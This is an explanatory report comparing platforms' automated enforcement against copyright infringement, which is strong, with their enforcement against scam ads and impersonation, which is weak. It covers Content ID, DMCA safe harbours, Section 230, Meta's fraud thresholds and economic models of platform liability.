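# Why automated enforcement is strong against copyright infringement and weak against fraud and impersonation

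## The systems, the harms and the law

Online platforms, banks and AI developers all run enforcement systems, which are the software, rules and staff they use to detect and act on prohibited content, payments or requests. These systems deal with some harms much better than others. Copyright infringement is the usual example of strong enforcement. YouTube, Google's video platform, processed 2,502,941,368 copyright claims in 2025 through Content ID, its automated system, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Enforcement against fraud looks much weaker. Staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, estimated in December 2024 that the company was showing its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning paid advertisements with clear signs of deceiving people to take their money. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported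 the estimate from internal documents in November 2025, in an article that the Pulitzer Prizes later republished. Meta said the documents gave a selective view.

The two figures measure different things. YouTube's counts the actions taken through Content ID in a year, including mistaken ones, but not the infringing videos that the system missed. In over 90% of cases, the rights holder left the video up and took its advertising income. Meta's figure counts how many times in a day users were shown scam ads that the company had failed to stop, so one ad that a million people see adds a million to the total. It leaves out the scam ads that Meta removed, which the company put at more than 134 million for 2025 up to early November. Whether enforcement is stronger against copyright infringement than against scams depends on what the systems do and on what counts as success.

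### From detection to appeal

Most enforcement systems follow the same steps: detection, a score, a threshold above which the company acts, the action, and an appeal. The two main forms of detection are matching and classification. Matching compares an item with a reference file, a stored copy or fingerprint of known material. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a prohibited category. It relies on patterns in past cases because it has no original to compare the item with.

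Content ID works by matching uploads against a database of copyrighted works. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues describe its steps in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (2026), an audit of the system. A rights holder supplies a recording or film, states which rights it owns in which countries, and chooses in advance what YouTube should do with any match: block the video, track its audience, or run ads on it and pay the rights holder. The software reduces each new upload to a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary of its sound or picture, and searches the database for that fingerprint. For music, it tries to match the recording first and then, if that fails, the melody, so it can catch cover versions. When it finds a match, it applies the chosen action without human involvement.

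Advertisers on Meta bid against one another for space on users' screens. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to reporting republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta bans an advertiser only when that estimate reaches 95%. A likely scammer who scores lower has to pay more to win the auction.

Lowering the threshold for enforcement reduces false negatives, which are prohibited items the company misses, but increases false positives, which are legitimate items it wrongly acts on. Suppose a classifier accurately estimates the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, so that out of 100 advertisers who score 80%, 80 are fraudsters. If the company sets the threshold at 95%, all 100 keep advertising, which makes 80 false negatives. If it lowers the threshold to 80%, it bans all 100, which stops the 80 fraudsters but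 makes 20 false positives. The right threshold depends on which error does more harm, and to whom, and the company cannot decide that from the data alone. Reducing both errors at once takes better information, such as a check of the advertiser's identity.

The actions range from charging more for an ad to removing content or closing an account. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, a copyright claim usually affects only the video, while a copyright strike, which follows a successful formal request for removal, counts against the whole channel. If an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the dispute goes first to the rights holder, which has up to 30 days to respond. If it doesn't respond, the claim ends. If it upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the rights holder then has seven days to file a formal legal request for removal or the claim ends. YouTube holds the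 video's advertising income until the dispute is resolved.

### Measuring strength

The obvious measure is the share of violations that a system catches:

caught ÷ (caught + missed)

The second term in the bracket is hard to measure because a company does not record the violations it misses. Researchers can get round this by uploading material whose status they already know. Arnórsson and colleagues did this with music, and Content ID flagged about 90% of works from major labels and roughly half of those from other labels. So a system can work much better for some complainants than for others, even when the harm is the same.

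That ratio is also of little use without the share of actions that were correct, since a company could catch every violation by blocking everything. Disputes give only a rough estimate of that share, because some uploaders with a good case never file one and others win only because the rights holder didn't respond by the deadline.

Speed also matters, as does reach, the number of people who saw an item before it came down. Content ID checks a video against its database without waiting for a complaint, whereas a complaint-based procedure leaves the item up until somebody finds it. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows at any given moment* described a set of unauthorised clips with over 250 million views in total, including Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*, which more than 200,000 people had watched. A YouTube spokesman replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion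 videos in a year, but that figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

Enforcement errors harm different parties. The studio loses when Content ID misses a film, and the uploader loses when it flags a lawful video. A missed scam ad harms the person who pays the fraudster. When a platform wrongly blocks an advertiser, an honest business loses its campaign and the platform loses the fee. The law can encourage wrongful removals, because a company that must remove material after a complaint or face liability will find removing lawful material safer than checking it. Fiala and Husovec (2018) see this over-removal as a clear problem with the legal framework, caused by its incentives.

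### The harms

Copyright infringement is copying, performing or distributing a protected work without the owner's permission or a legal exception. The main US exception is fair use, which covers some criticism, news reporting and teaching. Infringement depends on how an upload relates to an original, but even a perfect match does not prove infringement, because the uploader may hold a licence.

Scams reach people through paid ads, such as those Meta sells, and through free channels, which Meta calls "organic". Organic scams include fake dating profiles, false listings on Facebook Marketplace and bogus cures in groups for cancer patients. Meta's staff estimated that there were 22 billion organic scam attempts a day.

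Impersonation means posing as a real person, brand or institution, with or without AI-generated media. Scams often rely on it, harming both the person impersonated and the person deceived. In *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that John Suddeth and Sara Perkins, two financial advisers in Florida, say fraudsters used their likenesses to draw investors into a stock scheme. The scheme cost the investors money and took away the advisers' control over their own likenesses. Private people are impersonated too. Horwitz describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account began to promote cryptocurrency. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then, a former colleague who thought he was talking to her had lost C$40,000.

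Non-consensual intimate images are real or synthetic sexual images of a person shared without that person's consent. They are prohibited because the person did not consent, even if nobody is deceived and no money changes hands. Software cannot determine from an image whether the person consented.

### Copyright: a safe harbour with conditions

US law treats these harms under separate statutes, and the one for copyright is the most detailed. Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a company that stores material for its users owes no damages for their infringements as long as it meets certain conditions. An immunity of this conditional kind is a safe harbour. The statute, in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, sets these conditions for hosting companies:

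- The company does not know of the infringement, or of facts that make it apparent, or it acts quickly once it does know.
- It earns nothing directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.
- It names an agent to receive complaints, and removes material "expeditiously" after a valid one.
- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and it does not interfere with the standard technical measures that owners use to identify their works.

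The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the complaint procedure, called notice and takedown. The owner or an agent sends a signed notice that identifies the work and the copy's location, states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and affirms under penalty of perjury that the sender has the right to act for the owner. The sender doesn't need a lawyer, and the work doesn't have to be registered. The company removes the material and tells the uploader, who may send a counter-notice that accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The company must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court. An owner can also get a subpoena from a court clerk requiring the company to identify the uploader.

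The procedure is easy to automate. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports over five billion removal requests to Google Search in 2025, many of them for pages that Google had never indexed.

Section 512 imposes no duty to monitor for infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes it as a "grand bargain" in which internet companies get protection from liability in return for cooperating with copyright owners. A company may ignore a notice, but it then loses its protection for that material. Content ID, which scans every upload, goes well beyond what the statute requires. YouTube launched it in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion.

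The bargain is attractive because a company outside the harbour risks large damages. A copyright owner may choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a suit over 10,000 songs, the ordinary range is $7.5 million to $300 million, and the wilful maximum is $1.5 billion. These ranges do not depend on the number of views. But the owner of a US work must register it before suing, and a company outside the harbour keeps every other defence, so the owner must still prove that the company is liable for what its users did.

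### Fraud and impersonation: Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, is an obstacle to suits against online services over scams. Its central clause (US Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) explains that courts read this clause broadly. Since *Zeran v. America Online*, an influential early appeals ruling, it has barred suits over a service's decisions to publish, withdraw or alter what others post. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

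Unlike Section 512, Section 230's central clause does not require a company to have a complaints agent, remove material after notice or keep a policy on repeat offenders. Ignoring a valid copyright notice therefore puts a company's immunity at risk, while ignoring a report of a scam generally does not.

Section 230 also has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and sex trafficking. The most important exception here is for intellectual property, since the section does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Copyright claims therefore fall outside its broad immunity, and platforms have to rely on the conditional immunity in section 512.

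Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only some claims over impersonation. It covers trademark claims, so a brand can sue over a copied logo. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that it does not cover false advertising claims, even though the same federal act governs both. A person whose face appears in a fake endorsement may invoke the right of publicity, a state-law right to sue over the commercial use of one's identity, but Brannon and Holmes report that courts disagree on whether the exception applies. The Third Circuit lets such claims proceed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Meta and Google have their headquarters, limits the exception to federal intellectual property and bars them. Someone who loses money to a fake ad owns no intellectual property in it, so the exception doesn't apply and the platform keeps its full immunity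 against that person's claim.

Recent rulings on scam ads mostly follow this pattern, with one exception. In June 2026 a federal judge in Baltimore held that Section 230 protected Meta against a suit over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). In March, the court hearing the Florida advisers' case had dismissed their original complaint on the same ground. But in a sister case, *Bouck*, the judge in the Florida case found that the immunity did not apply because Meta's own AI advertising tools had generated the offending images and text. Section 230 covers only content that others provide, and a company that helps create an ad is partly its author. *Bouck* later failed on unrelated securities grounds, so the finding has not yet cost Meta anything in that litigation.

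A further ruling affects the cost of defending such suits. In August 2026, in litigation over social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make platforms immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A platform that loses a Section 230 argument before a trial judge can no longer appeal immediately. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that platforms will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can appeal. The ruling does not change the scope of Section 230's protection against liability.

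Whether a person can get an intimate image of themselves removed can depend on which law applies. Only the copyright owner can send a DMCA notice, and the owner is normally whoever took the picture. Under the Copyright Office's guidance, a person can therefore demand the removal of a leaked selfie, but usually not of a photograph that a former partner took. Other remedies came from state law and each website's own rules until 2025, when Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a separate removal law for such images.

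The rules are different in the European Union. Arnórsson and colleagues explain that YouTube avoids copyright liability there if it makes best efforts to obtain licences, uses state-of-the-art filters, responds quickly to notices and prevents new uploads of the same work. These duties come from two EU laws, the 2019 copyright directive (Article 17) and the Digital Services Act (Article 6). Article 6 applies to hosting companies generally and covers all illegal content, including fraud. It protects a host from liability until the host knows of the content, and after that only if the host acts quickly. A platform that ignores a clear report of a scam can therefore lose this protection. Among the harms compared, though, only copyright infringement comes with something close to a duty to filter.

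### Four explanations

Four explanations for the contrast recur in the debate. The liability explanation is that companies enforce hard where the law makes them liable for harm that passes through their service, and do less where it shields them. The complainant-power explanation is that studios and record labels can find violations, report them in bulk, sue and withhold their catalogues, while most scam victims can do none of this. The revenue explanation is that companies are slow to remove what earns them money, and a scam ad earns money for as long as it runs. The technical explanation is that software can compare a copy with its original but has nothing to compare a new lie with. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reported that Meta made a similar argument in September 2026, when it told a court that shielding users from all misleading content is an "impossible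 task".

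## What economic theory predicts

A company that sells advertising has to decide how sure it must be of fraud before it blocks an ad. Each of the four explanations points to something that affects this decision. Suppose that a classifier estimates the probability p that an ad is fraudulent, and that its estimates are accurate. For a company that cares only about profit, the choice then depends on three amounts:

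- m is the profit on the ad, which the company earns whether the ad is honest or not.
- G is the further loss from wrongly blocking a legitimate advertiser, mainly the future business of a customer who goes elsewhere.
- H is what the company itself loses when a fraudulent ad runs. It includes damages, fines and refunds, and the income that disappears when users or other advertisers leave.

The victim's loss is part of H only if something, such as a court judgment, makes the company pay for it.

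### The threshold

If the company runs the ad, it earns m and expects to lose pH. If it blocks the ad, it gives up m, and there is a probability of 1 − p that it has turned away an honest customer and loses G as well. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

pH ≥ m + (1 − p)G

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = (m + G) ÷ (H + G)

Let m be 1 and G be 10, so that losing an honest advertiser costs ten times the profit on one ad. If H is 1.58, the threshold is 11 ÷ 11.58, or 95%, the level at which Meta bans advertisers. If H is 20, the threshold falls to 11 ÷ 30, or 37%. If H is below 1, the threshold exceeds 100%, and the company blocks nothing, however accurate the classifier, because even an ad that is certain to be fraudulent brings in more than it costs the company.

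These numbers are only illustrative, and other values also give 95%. If G is 100, for example, H must be about 6.3. A high threshold therefore does not show that a company loses little from fraud, because the threshold may be high when the company would lose a lot by offending honest customers.

A better classifier changes the scores ads receive but not the threshold for blocking them. It moves the scores of fraudulent ads towards 100% and those of honest ads towards zero, which helps a company that wants to block fraud. If H is smaller than m, the company has no use for this improvement, so even a good detector can go unused. The company may also never build one, because blocking an ad that is certainly fraudulent saves it only 0.58 when H is 1.58, compared with 19 when H is 20.

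The same arithmetic limits what a company will pay for a human review or an identity check. A conclusive check is worth most when the ad's score is exactly at the threshold. There, it is worth at most 0.55 with H at 1.58 and about 7 with H at 20. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann 2023) describes a more general model, built by the law professor James Grimmelmann and the economist Pengfei Zhang, in which the platform sees only the probability that an item is harmful and can take it down, leave it up, or pay to find out.

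Liability and powerful complainants both raise H. Revenue affects m, and technical difficulty affects the scores, since a classifier that cannot distinguish fraud from honest business scores few ads above any threshold. All four explanations could be true at once.

The formula also shows why a platform may lose little by acting on copyright infringement. Rights holders usually claim the advertising income from a matched video instead of blocking the video, so YouTube keeps the video and its audience. If m is zero, G is 1 and H is 20, the threshold is about 5%. A platform has no similar compromise available when it blocks a paying advertiser.

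### The least-cost avoider

The economic argument for liability starts from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 principle that the law should place the cost of a harm on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can avoid it most cheaply. A fraudster can avoid the harm for nothing by not committing fraud, while a platform has to pay for software and staff. But Spier and Van Loo (2025) point out that online wrongdoers are often anonymous, abroad or "judgment-proof", meaning they have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. The threat of damages doesn't deter such people, so the question becomes which other party can prevent the harm most cheaply.

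Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, argues that the bank or payment company is usually better placed than the victim to prevent fraud. One of his examples is a fake invoice emailed to a business. The business has typically never seen the trick before, but its bank has dealt with it for years and can look for unusual payments in its transaction data. Moore is less sure about money-transfer firms such as Western Union, which often don't know what a payment is for. On this view, liability depends on knowledge and control, so a company may have to pay even when somebody else is more to blame.

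The principle concerns what the law ought to do. It can predict how companies will behave only when combined with the threshold formula, in which liability increases H and should therefore make enforcement stricter. However, liability does not necessarily increase visible spending on security. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson compared banks in the early 1990s and found that American banks, which had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals, bought less security hardware than British banks. He concluded that the British banks wanted the hardware mainly as evidence against customers who complained.

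Spier and Van Loo argue that the case for liability is strongest when the victim doesn't use the platform. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake cannot protect herself by closing an account, and the platform loses no customer by ignoring her. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. People who fall for scam ads, by contrast, are users and can at least leave the platform.

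### Complainants, large and small

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to pursue interests their members share. Each member benefits whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes his conclusion that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is small or some special device, such as coercion, makes them.

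Suppose piracy costs three studios $100 million each, and scams cost a million people $300 each. The total is $300 million in both cases. Now suppose a $10 million campaign would halve the losses. Any one of the studios would save $50 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign even if the other two gave nothing. Each scam victim would save $150, and none of them would pay $10 million for that. Many wouldn't even give $10, since one contribution makes no difference to the outcome. Future victims are even harder to organise, because they don't know that they will be scammed.

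Class actions exist partly to solve this problem, by pooling claims too small to bring alone. But they work only if the law allows the underlying claim. When users brought a class action against Google over an advertiser that had tricked them into buying unwanted mobile phone services, the court dismissed it under Section 230.

Olson's argument also fits the history of the two statutes. Spier and Van Loo report that Hollywood and its allies, with close ties to the White House and Congress, strongly influenced the DMCA, while no comparable industry opposed the technology companies' lobbyists over Section 230. If so, the complainants helped to write the liability rules, and their power and the platforms' liability are not separate causes. Spier and Van Loo also mention the influence of a federal working group that had spent two years on copyright and taken comments from more than 150 organisations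 and individuals. Its report drew on economics in a way that the debates over other kinds of platform liability did not.

Marc Galanter, a law professor, made a related argument about the courts in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He divided litigants into "one-shotters", who go to court only occasionally, like a spouse in a divorce, and "repeat players", who bring or defend many similar cases. Repeat players litigate differently and have several advantages, some of which Grossman, Kritzer and Macaulay describe in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999). A manufacturer that expects challenges to a particular part can pay for research in advance, refine its legal strategy from one case to the next, and build informal relations with judges and clerks. It can also settle the cases it might lose and fight those that could produce a useful precedent.

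Unlike a scam victim, a record label has the advantages of a repeat player when it deals with a platform. The platform is a repeat player too. Spier and Van Loo describe how Amazon moved nearly every product liability case against it from state to federal court, where judges are reluctant to change state law. Amazon has reason to care which court develops the law over the next decade, but a customer with one injury does not. Copyright disputes, by contrast, often have repeat players on both sides.

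How much repeat play matters is disputed. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* points to a large body of research in which repeat players do better, but much of that research compares organisations with individuals. Organisations also tend to have more money and may bring stronger cases, either of which could explain their success. Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, writes that nobody has yet shown repeat play to be important in litigation. On platforms, a cleaner test would compare large and small complainants who suffer the same harm under the same law.

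### Effort goes where somebody measures it

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied another reason for uneven enforcement in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure only some tasks and pays for results on those, the worker shifts effort to them from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the test leaves out. When two tasks compete for the same time, the worker will do both only if an extra hour on either brings the same reward. An employer can therefore do better by paying a flat wage than by rewarding the measurable task heavily.

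Suppose that an enforcement team's next hour of work on copyright notices saves the company 5 units, and the next hour on scams saves it 3. The team should work on copyright until the easiest savings are gone and another hour there also saves only 3. The company can see the savings from copyright work because rights holders search for copies of their works, count what remains and time the removals, but far fewer people count the scams that a platform misses.

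This theory also implies that pressure over one harm can weaken enforcement against another. If a new law penalises slow removal of intimate images, a team of fixed size may spend less time on scams. Enforcement against both can improve if the work overlaps, as when an identity check built for one purpose also exposes other offenders. If the law measures speed but not accuracy, the company has a reason to remove material quickly, even if some of it is lawful.

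### Formal models of platform liability

In recent models, wrongdoers may also respond to prices and to the risk of detection. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies a single platform that charges firms for each contact with a user. Some firms are safe and some are harmful, and the platform cannot tell them apart without an audit, which becomes more expensive the more harmful firms the platform tries to catch. Users join for free and cannot refuse contact with the firms, as with advertising on social media.

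Suppose a safe firm gains 20 from each contact with a user and has a 10% chance of costing the user 100. A harmful firm gains 30 and has a 50% chance of causing the same loss. One firm in ten is harmful, and no firm can pay damages. Society would be better off without the harmful firms, since they gain 30 from each contact but cost users an average of 50.

The platform charges 20, the most that safe firms will pay. Harmful firms can afford more, so the price doesn't keep them out. Without liability, the platform earns 20 from each of their contacts and loses nothing, so it does no auditing, even though the model makes the first small amount almost free. It starts to audit only when it must pay more than 40 of each loss of 100, because each contact by a harmful firm then costs it more on average than the 20 it earns. This matches the earlier result that a company blocks nothing when H is below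 m.

Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability is often less than the full harm. In this example it is 80. The platform then loses 20 on each contact that a harmful firm makes, which equals the net loss to society. If it had to pay the full 100, it would lose 30 and spend too much on auditing. But this result depends on counting the harmful firm's profit as a benefit to society. That may be reasonable for a careless manufacturer, but few people would say the same of a fraudster. Without that profit in the calculation, full liability becomes the right level in this example.

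Several of the extensions bear on the contrast between copyright and fraud:

- When audits sometimes block safe firms by mistake, the platform loses their fees and has even less reason to audit. The best level of liability is then the same or higher.
- Liability can help even if audits detect nothing, because it leads the platform to raise its price. This works only where harmful firms are less willing to pay than safe ones.
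- A non-refundable entry fee can deter harmful firms if the platform also audits. With the numbers above, a fee of 20 would keep them out once the platform caught more than a third of them. Without liability, though, the platform would rather have their business.
- On a shopping site, where buyers can refuse to buy, liability is unnecessary if they can see how carefully the platform checks sellers and take all the harm into account.

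Hua and Spier don't let the platform in their model charge detected wrongdoers more instead of blocking them, because that would give it a stronger incentive to keep them. Meta does charge likely scammers more. In the threshold formula, with G at 10 and H at 1.58, a surcharge that raises m from 1 to 2 lifts the threshold from 95% to above 100%, so the platform stops blocking altogether. The surcharge may still drive some fraudsters away, an effect the formula doesn't include.

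*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) reaches a less favourable conclusion about platform liability. In its model, sellers choose how much to spend on safety, and they spend less when the platform takes on part of the liability, so mandatory platform liability can leave consumers worse off. Zennyo finds it less likely to help when sellers are judgment-proof, which is when Hua and Spier recommend it. The results are closer when Zennyo lets the platform screen out judgment-proof sellers, because liability then encourages screening and becomes more beneficial. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the platform can identify bad sellers, and on whether sellers would make their products safer if they had to pay damages themselves. People who set out to commit fraud would rarely do so.

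*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) models a monopoly marketplace where innovators compete with imitators, some of whom infringe intellectual property. Buyers know when they are getting an imitation, and they benefit from the competition. In the model, the law requires the platform to meet a minimum standard of screening and to remove any infringer it identifies. The platform is assumed never to remove a lawful seller by mistake.

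The platform in this model may choose not to screen even when screening costs nothing, because cheap imitations attract buyers and so increase sales. A law that forces it to screen raises an innovator's profit from each buyer but may reduce the number of buyers. If buyers are very sensitive to the loss of cheap alternatives, innovators earn less and develop fewer products, and everyone in the model is worse off, including the innovators the law was meant to protect. The model fits a marketplace for copycat goods better than a video site, because its screening makes no errors and each product has only one imitator.

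### Reputation, over-removal and small sellers

The main argument against liability is that competition and reputation can make H large without any law. Spier and Van Loo set out a version by the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argue that customers pay more for safe products, so sellers profit from safety even without liability. The argument extends to free services. If better enforcement attracts a million users, and advertisers will pay more to reach them than the enforcement costs, the platform profits from enforcing. Advertisers can also leave on their own. X, formerly Twitter, risked losing $75 million in 2023 as advertisers withdrew after its owner, Elon Musk, posted an antisemitic conspiracy theory. If each fraudulent ad cost a platform 20 in lost business, its threshold in the earlier example would be 37% even with complete legal immunity.

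There is also limited evidence that liability improves safety. An influential study of many industries by George Priest found no connection between growth in product liability suits and accident rates. However, other rules were changing over the same period, so the study does not rule out an effect.

Market pressure gives platforms little incentive to stop scam ads. People cannot easily compare the risk of fraud on two platforms before choosing one, and many underestimate it, so a platform gains few users by being safer. Market pressure also does little to protect people who don't use the platform.

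The contrast is also hard to explain by companies' concern for their reputation among users. Most viewers don't mind finding a free pirated film, and some look for one, but nobody wants to lose money to a scam. If pressure from users determined how hard companies worked on enforcement, it should be stronger against scams than against copyright infringement. This objection doesn't apply to reputation among suppliers, such as film studios, but that is a form of complainant power.

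The other objection is that liability causes over-removal. Grimmelmann explained the mechanism in a talk that the law professor Rebecca Tushnet wrote up in *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium* (2023). A fully liable platform bears all the harm from bad content but receives only part of the benefit from good content, so it removes too much. Suppose that H is 20, and that a wrongly blocked advertiser loses 15 in sales, which the platform doesn't bear. Counting that loss would raise G from 10 to 25 and the threshold from 37% to 58%. The platform therefore blocks advertisers who score between 37% and 58%, although it should let them run once their lost sales are counted.

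Notice and takedown is supposed to avoid this by making the platform act only on specific information. According to Tushnet's notes, Grimmelmann argued that it fails when false notices cost nothing to send. Complainants then send notices without investigating, so the notices carry little information. The result is much the same as under strict liability, where the platform pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

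De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*, model a filter that makes more mistakes as it becomes stricter. To illustrate, if 50 of 1,000 uploads infringe, a filter that catches 90% of infringing uploads and wrongly blocks 9% of lawful ones would block 45 infringing uploads and about 86 lawful ones. De Chiara and colleagues find that putting liability on platforms alone may backfire, and they would also penalise rights holders who send inaccurate notices. In their model, the platform must filter in advance and challenges notices it thinks are wrong.

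Small advertisers may suffer most from over-removal. If m stays at 1, suppose losing an honest advertiser costs the company 1 when the advertiser is small and 100 when it is large. When H rises from 1.58 to 20, the removal threshold falls from 78% to 10% for the small advertiser, but only from 99% to 84% for the large one. A small advertiser with a 50% score would then lose its account, while a large one with the same score would keep advertising. A large fraudulent advertiser can also do more damage, which would narrow the gap if the company had to pay for that damage. De Chiara and colleagues mention a model by Feher in which a platform punishes only the creators who cause little harm and bring in little profit.

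### Telling the explanations apart

Because the explanations overlap, a useful test has to change one factor while the others stay the same. A new law does this fairly well, because the complainants, the income from each ad and the software are much the same a week before and a week after it takes effect. But companies may prepare in advance, which spreads any jump in enforcement over a longer period, and a law that requires better complaints also gives the software better information. Another test is to compare complainants who suffer the same harm, which keeps the law constant, but a large record label may get better results partly because it supplies cleaner reference files.

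When a company has a detector but doesn't use it, the reason is harder to interpret, because the company may be protecting its income from fraudsters or its relations with honest advertisers. The clearest cases are ads that were almost certainly fraudulent. When p is close to 1, G hardly matters and the condition for blocking becomes H ≥ m. If the company still runs the ad, fear of offending an honest advertiser cannot be the reason. Testing the technical explanation calls for comparing harms that are equally easy to detect but fall under different laws.

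| Explanation | Effect on the decision to block | Prediction that the others do not make |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Raises H by making the company pay for harm | Enforcement jumps when the law changes, even if complainants, income and software stay the same |
| Complainant power | Raises H through lawsuits, repeated reports and lost business | The same harm gets different treatment depending on who complains, even under the same law |
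| Company revenue | Raises m, the profit that the company gives up by blocking | Accurate detectors sit idle where acting on them would cost income |
| Technical difficulty | Leaves the scores too uncertain to reach the threshold | Enforcement is strong where detection is easy and weak where it is hard, whatever the law |

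## How much technical difficulty explains

The technical explanation for weak enforcement against fraud is that software has no original to compare a scam with. An ad for concert tickets is fraudulent if the seller doesn't intend to deliver them, but its wording can be identical to an honest ad's. Reviewers have to infer the seller's intention from indirect evidence, while scammers keep producing new ads and changing them to get past review.

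People who upload pirated films also try to avoid detection, by cropping the picture, flipping it left to right or speeding up the sound. But too many changes make a film unwatchable, so every usable copy still resembles the original. A fraudster can replace the product, the face, the text and the website all at once, as long as the new ad persuades people to pay. If this difference is the main reason automated enforcement works better against copyright infringement, enforcement against fraud would be weaker under any law.

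### Matching a copy

Content ID first turns the rights holder's reference file into a fingerprint. Audio fingerprinting typically divides the sound into short slices and records which frequencies are loudest in each, because that pattern survives compression and background noise. The software fingerprints every upload the same way and looks for a run of slices that match a reference in the same order, so it can find thirty seconds of a song in the middle of an hour-long video.

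One upload can draw several claims. Arnórsson and colleagues give the example of a label claiming the recording while a music publisher claims the composition. The owner's instructions can also differ by country, as YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains, so an owner may run ads on a video in one country and block it in another. Some owners can use a separate tool to claim videos the software missed.

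How much a matching system catches depends on its files as well as its software:

share caught = share of works with a usable reference file × share of those works that the software recognises

For the second term, Arnórsson and colleagues rely on tests by Google engineers of a similar music-recognition system. These tests imply that the software recognises about 90% of short, degraded clips and 99.7% of full tracks. If only half the songs in a group have reference files, improving the software from 90% to 99.7% would raise the share caught from 45% to about 50%, while obtaining the missing files would raise it to 90%. Missing files probably also explain much of the gap between major labels and the rest, since Content ID named the right work in 97.9% of its claims on protected recordings. Some smaller labels may also have chosen not to make claims.

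Platforms find copies of known images in a similar way, by hash matching. A hash is a short string of digits that software computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash changes slightly when the picture changes slightly. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook published in 2019, shrinks the image to 64 by 64 pixels, measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark, and records a one for each measurement above the median and a zero for each one below it. Companies commonly treat two images as a match if no more than 31 of the 256 digits differ, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 128.

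A hash database covers only images that somebody has already identified, so it misses unreported images, including newly generated ones. Platforms use such databases against child abuse images. Similarly, StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults hash their own intimate images on their own devices and send only the hashes to participating companies. Once the person has reported an image, the software only has to recognise copies, not determine whether the person consented.

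### Scoring a new advertiser

A fraud classifier combines many weak signals. They can come from the account (its age, or the devices that log in to it), the payment method, the ad's text and pictures, and the landing page that opens when someone clicks the ad.

Suppose that 1% of advertisers are fraudulent, which is odds of 1 to 99. If new accounts are five times as common among fraudsters as among honest advertisers, a new account raises the odds to 5 to 99. A payment card that a banned advertiser has also used might be 20 times as common among fraudsters, which raises the odds to 100 to 99, or about even. A website registered that week might be four times as common, which raises them to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. Each signal could have an innocent explanation, and together they still fall short of the 95% at which Meta bans an advertiser. A real classifier has to allow for overlap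 between signals, since new businesses tend to have new websites.

To learn how much weight to give each signal, the classifier uses labels, which are records of whether past advertisers turned out to be fraudulent. Labels often arrive late. Someone who has bought fake concert tickets may not complain until the night of the concert, and someone in an investment scam may watch imaginary profits grow for months. By then the campaign is over, and the fraudster is running different ads. Many victims never complain, so their cases look honest in the data. When the company blocks an ad before it runs, it rarely learns whether the ad was fraudulent.

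Companies can reduce this delay. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) criticises Meta for not giving users adequate tools to report scam ads. It also suggests that Meta exchange warnings with banks, which often learn of a fraud when a customer tries to get the money back. Meta can still contest these preliminary findings.

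Labels also depend on what the company's rules prohibit. In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams. According to the reporting republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies and that the other 77% broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Those included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies. A perfect classifier trained on Meta's rules would have let them through, so the problem was the rules.

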